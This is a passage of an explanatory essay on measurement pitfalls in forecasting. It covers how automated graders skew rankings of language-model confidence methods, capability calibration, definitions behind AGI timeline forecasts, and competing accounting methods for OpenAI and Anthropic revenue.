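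Four small models answered 300 trivia questions. A person and a range of automated graders, including exact match, text overlap with various cutoffs and two AI judges, graded the answers. Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven ways of measuring a model's confidence, such as asking it for a number or calculating how probable its answer was. They sorted the automated graders into good, medium and bad by how well their grades matched the person's. The table shows results averaged over 12 combinations of model and question set (11 for the medium graders).

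| Grader | Average rank of the truly best method | Average rank of the truly worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 7 |
| Good | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Medium | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Bad | 4.4 | 4.1 |

A random order would give every method an average rank of 4, so the bad graders ranked the methods about as well as chance. In one case, Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, they gave the best method an average rank of 6.3 and the worst 1.3.

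Purely random grading mistakes would not normally reverse the order of the methods. They pull every method's AUROC towards 50% by the same proportion, so the order stays the same except for chance swaps between methods with close scores. A reversal as large as Qwen's suggests that the mistakes depend on the confidence. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier research that identified answer length as one common cause. A long answer tends to have a low probability, because each extra word lowers it, and it also matches a short reference badly. A method that mainly measures length can therefore score well under a grader that mainly penalises length.

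The cutoff can matter as much as the type of grader. For one model on TriviaQA, a text-overlap measure was among the good graders with a cutoff of 0.1 but only medium with 0.3, and exact match was among the bad ones. Human grades were also imperfect. Two people's agreement on that model's answers was 0.88 out of 1, and 0.75 on ambiguous questions.

Of the 61 papers on model confidence that Ilia and Aziz found using automated graders, only 14 compared the grades with human ones. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which was outside that survey, reports a manual audit of 100 answers in which an AI judge disagreed with people on less than 6%. If those mistakes were random, they would move the share of correct answers in any confidence group by at most 6 points. But *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation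 Methods* (2025) found that the same judge model can grade differently when its prompt changes. Reports of calibration figures should therefore include the judge's prompt, just as forecasts should include their resolution criteria.

### Confidence in one answer or in the model

Even with a perfect grader, "How confident are you?" can refer to two events. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in a particular response from the model's chance of answering the question correctly. The two can differ because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

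Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. Before it answers, the right confidence is 60%. Once it has written an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and an ideal judge of it would say 100% or 0%. Let μ be the model's success rate on the question and s its stated confidence before answering. Averaged over many attempts, the Brier score is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

This is the formula from the first section in different notation. Yang and colleagues remove the second term, which comes from the randomness of the answers, and score only (s − μ)². A model that says 60% about this problem gets a perfect 0 under their method and 0.24 under the ordinary Brier score.

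They call this "capability calibration", but it is stricter than calibration in the usual sense. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. If it always says 50%, it is perfectly calibrated over the set, but it scores 0.16 on their measure because it is 40 points off on every question. They can measure this because they used 100 attempts per question, which provide a reference class for each question, as replays of a Freeciv game could. The success rate still depends on the prompt and on how much randomness the settings allow.

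The results varied widely between models and subjects. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b stated its confidence as a number, it scored 0.019 on a set of mathematics problems and 0.189 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. On SimpleQA, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. Adjusting its stated confidence using other graded questions cut this to 0.027, but the model probably got very few of these questions right, so any consistently low confidence would have scored well.

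The distinction matters when someone is deciding how many attempts to run. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability μ, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ, so a 60% success rate becomes 97% with four attempts. Grading a single answer gives an estimate of μ that is either 0 or 1. For Qwen3-8B on the mathematics problems, predictions for 64 attempts based on such estimates had a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was 0.013 when a simple classifier estimated μ from the model's internal activations. A user who has only one answer still needs to know whether it is right, which can't be determined from the success rate.

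### Dates for general AI

Forecasts about AI often have familiar headlines, but few people look up the event being forecast. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI. A newspaper could report these as a disagreement of more than twenty years.

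Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people typically can. The institute's much more demanding milestone requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same post describes a third event, in which AI beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

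The institute's date is also conditional. The survey asked how likely it is that more than half of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, in what year. The median answers were 80% and 2050. Combining these medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times the 50% implied by a median year), and the chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panel's agreement makes this a forecast of R, the resolver's record, which people easily confuse with a forecast of the event. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found this confusion in an earlier report from the same panel. The report originally stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

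In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also believes that the panel has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress if it happens, and a 20% chance of seeing it if it doesn't. The chance that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then 0.9 × 23% + 0.2 × 77%, or 36%. The expected share of panellists who say "rapid" is different from both the chance of rapid progress and the chance of that verdict. If asked for this share, someone who was certain that 23% of the panel would say "rapid" whatever happened should answer 23%, and that answer would express no view about AI.

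The institute corrected its wording and defended the design, arguing that a question about the panel can be scored in 2030, whereas people might disagree about whether progress had been "rapid". This is a fair defence, but at least one panellist, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question. Titotal suggests asking for a probability on each question, which would show what the experts believe while still allowing forecasts to be scored.

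Different definitions seem unlikely to account for the whole gap between Legg and the experts, so some of it is probably a disagreement about AI itself. A system that met the institute's definition would presumably also count as Minimal AGI, so it should be no more likely than Minimal AGI to arrive by any given date. The experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of such a system by 2039, and therefore less before 2028. Someone could consistently hold that view and Legg's 65%, but they would have to expect, as some people do, many years between an AI with typical human abilities and one that beats most professionals at every desk job.

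Differences between groups are easier to measure, because the institute asks several groups the same questions. Superforecasters and experts differed by only three years on its AGI milestone, giving 2047 and 2050. On a narrower question, when AI will complete with 80% success software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the medians were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty the rest.

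Dividing the gap between Legg and the experts in the same way would require asking both sides about both milestones on the same day. The survey closed on 11 May 2026, half a year before Legg's forecast, so part of the gap may reflect news that came out in between. According to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, so he and Legg might disagree only about what to call it.

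### Two correct figures for one company's revenue

Replacing a vague word with a number does not always help. In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, was about $70 billion. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The figures differed because the higher one counted sales through cloud partners in full, to allow a comparison with Anthropic.

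If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's models, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. For sales through Microsoft's Azure, that share is 20%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. If the whole $20 billion difference came from such sales, customers were spending $25 billion a year through Azure and OpenAI was recording $5 billion of it. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product.

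A forecaster who gave a 70% chance that OpenAI's annualized revenue for September would exceed $60 billion would have been right by the first figure and wrong by the second. The earlier Metaculus question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) partly avoids this problem by asking for "publicly reported" revenue, but the resolver still has to choose when two published figures disagree.

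How revenue is counted also matters for the forecasts that Todd scored. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd counts this as far too low because the total was already $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the total at $105 billion in August but notes that this sum combines figures from two accounting methods.

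The total can be recalculated under a single method. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. Semafor reported in April that Anthropic's method would raise OpenAI's figure by up to $8 billion, and by September the increase was about $20 billion.

| Partner sales | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
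|---|---|---|---|
| As each company reports them | $40bn | $65bn | $105bn |
| Only the company's share | $40bn | $59–61bn | $99–101bn |
| In full | $48–60bn | $65bn | $113–125bn |

The total is above $90 billion in every row, so Todd's verdict on the superforecasters holds. Anthropic is also ahead of OpenAI in every row, although the lead could be as small as $5 billion. When two companies are closer than that, which is ahead can depend on the method. The criteria of Manifold's *Will Anthropic’s revenue run rate overtake OpenAI’s in 2026* (2026) allow figures from several news outlets but do not specify how to count partner sales.

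When revenue is growing this fast, the period over which it is measured matters even more than the treatment of partners. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicted that the leading company's annual revenue would exceed $45 billion in 2026. Manifold users bet on this, and the market's creator later specified that "annual revenue" meant total revenue from January to December, not the annualized rate at the end of the year.

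According to You and Bye, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter and reached $65 billion by the end of July. If it grew steadily to $27 billion by March and then to $65 billion, actual revenue from January through July was only about $18 billion. With no further growth, revenue for the full year would be about $46 billion, barely above the $45 billion needed for a Yes, although the annualized figure had passed that level months earlier.
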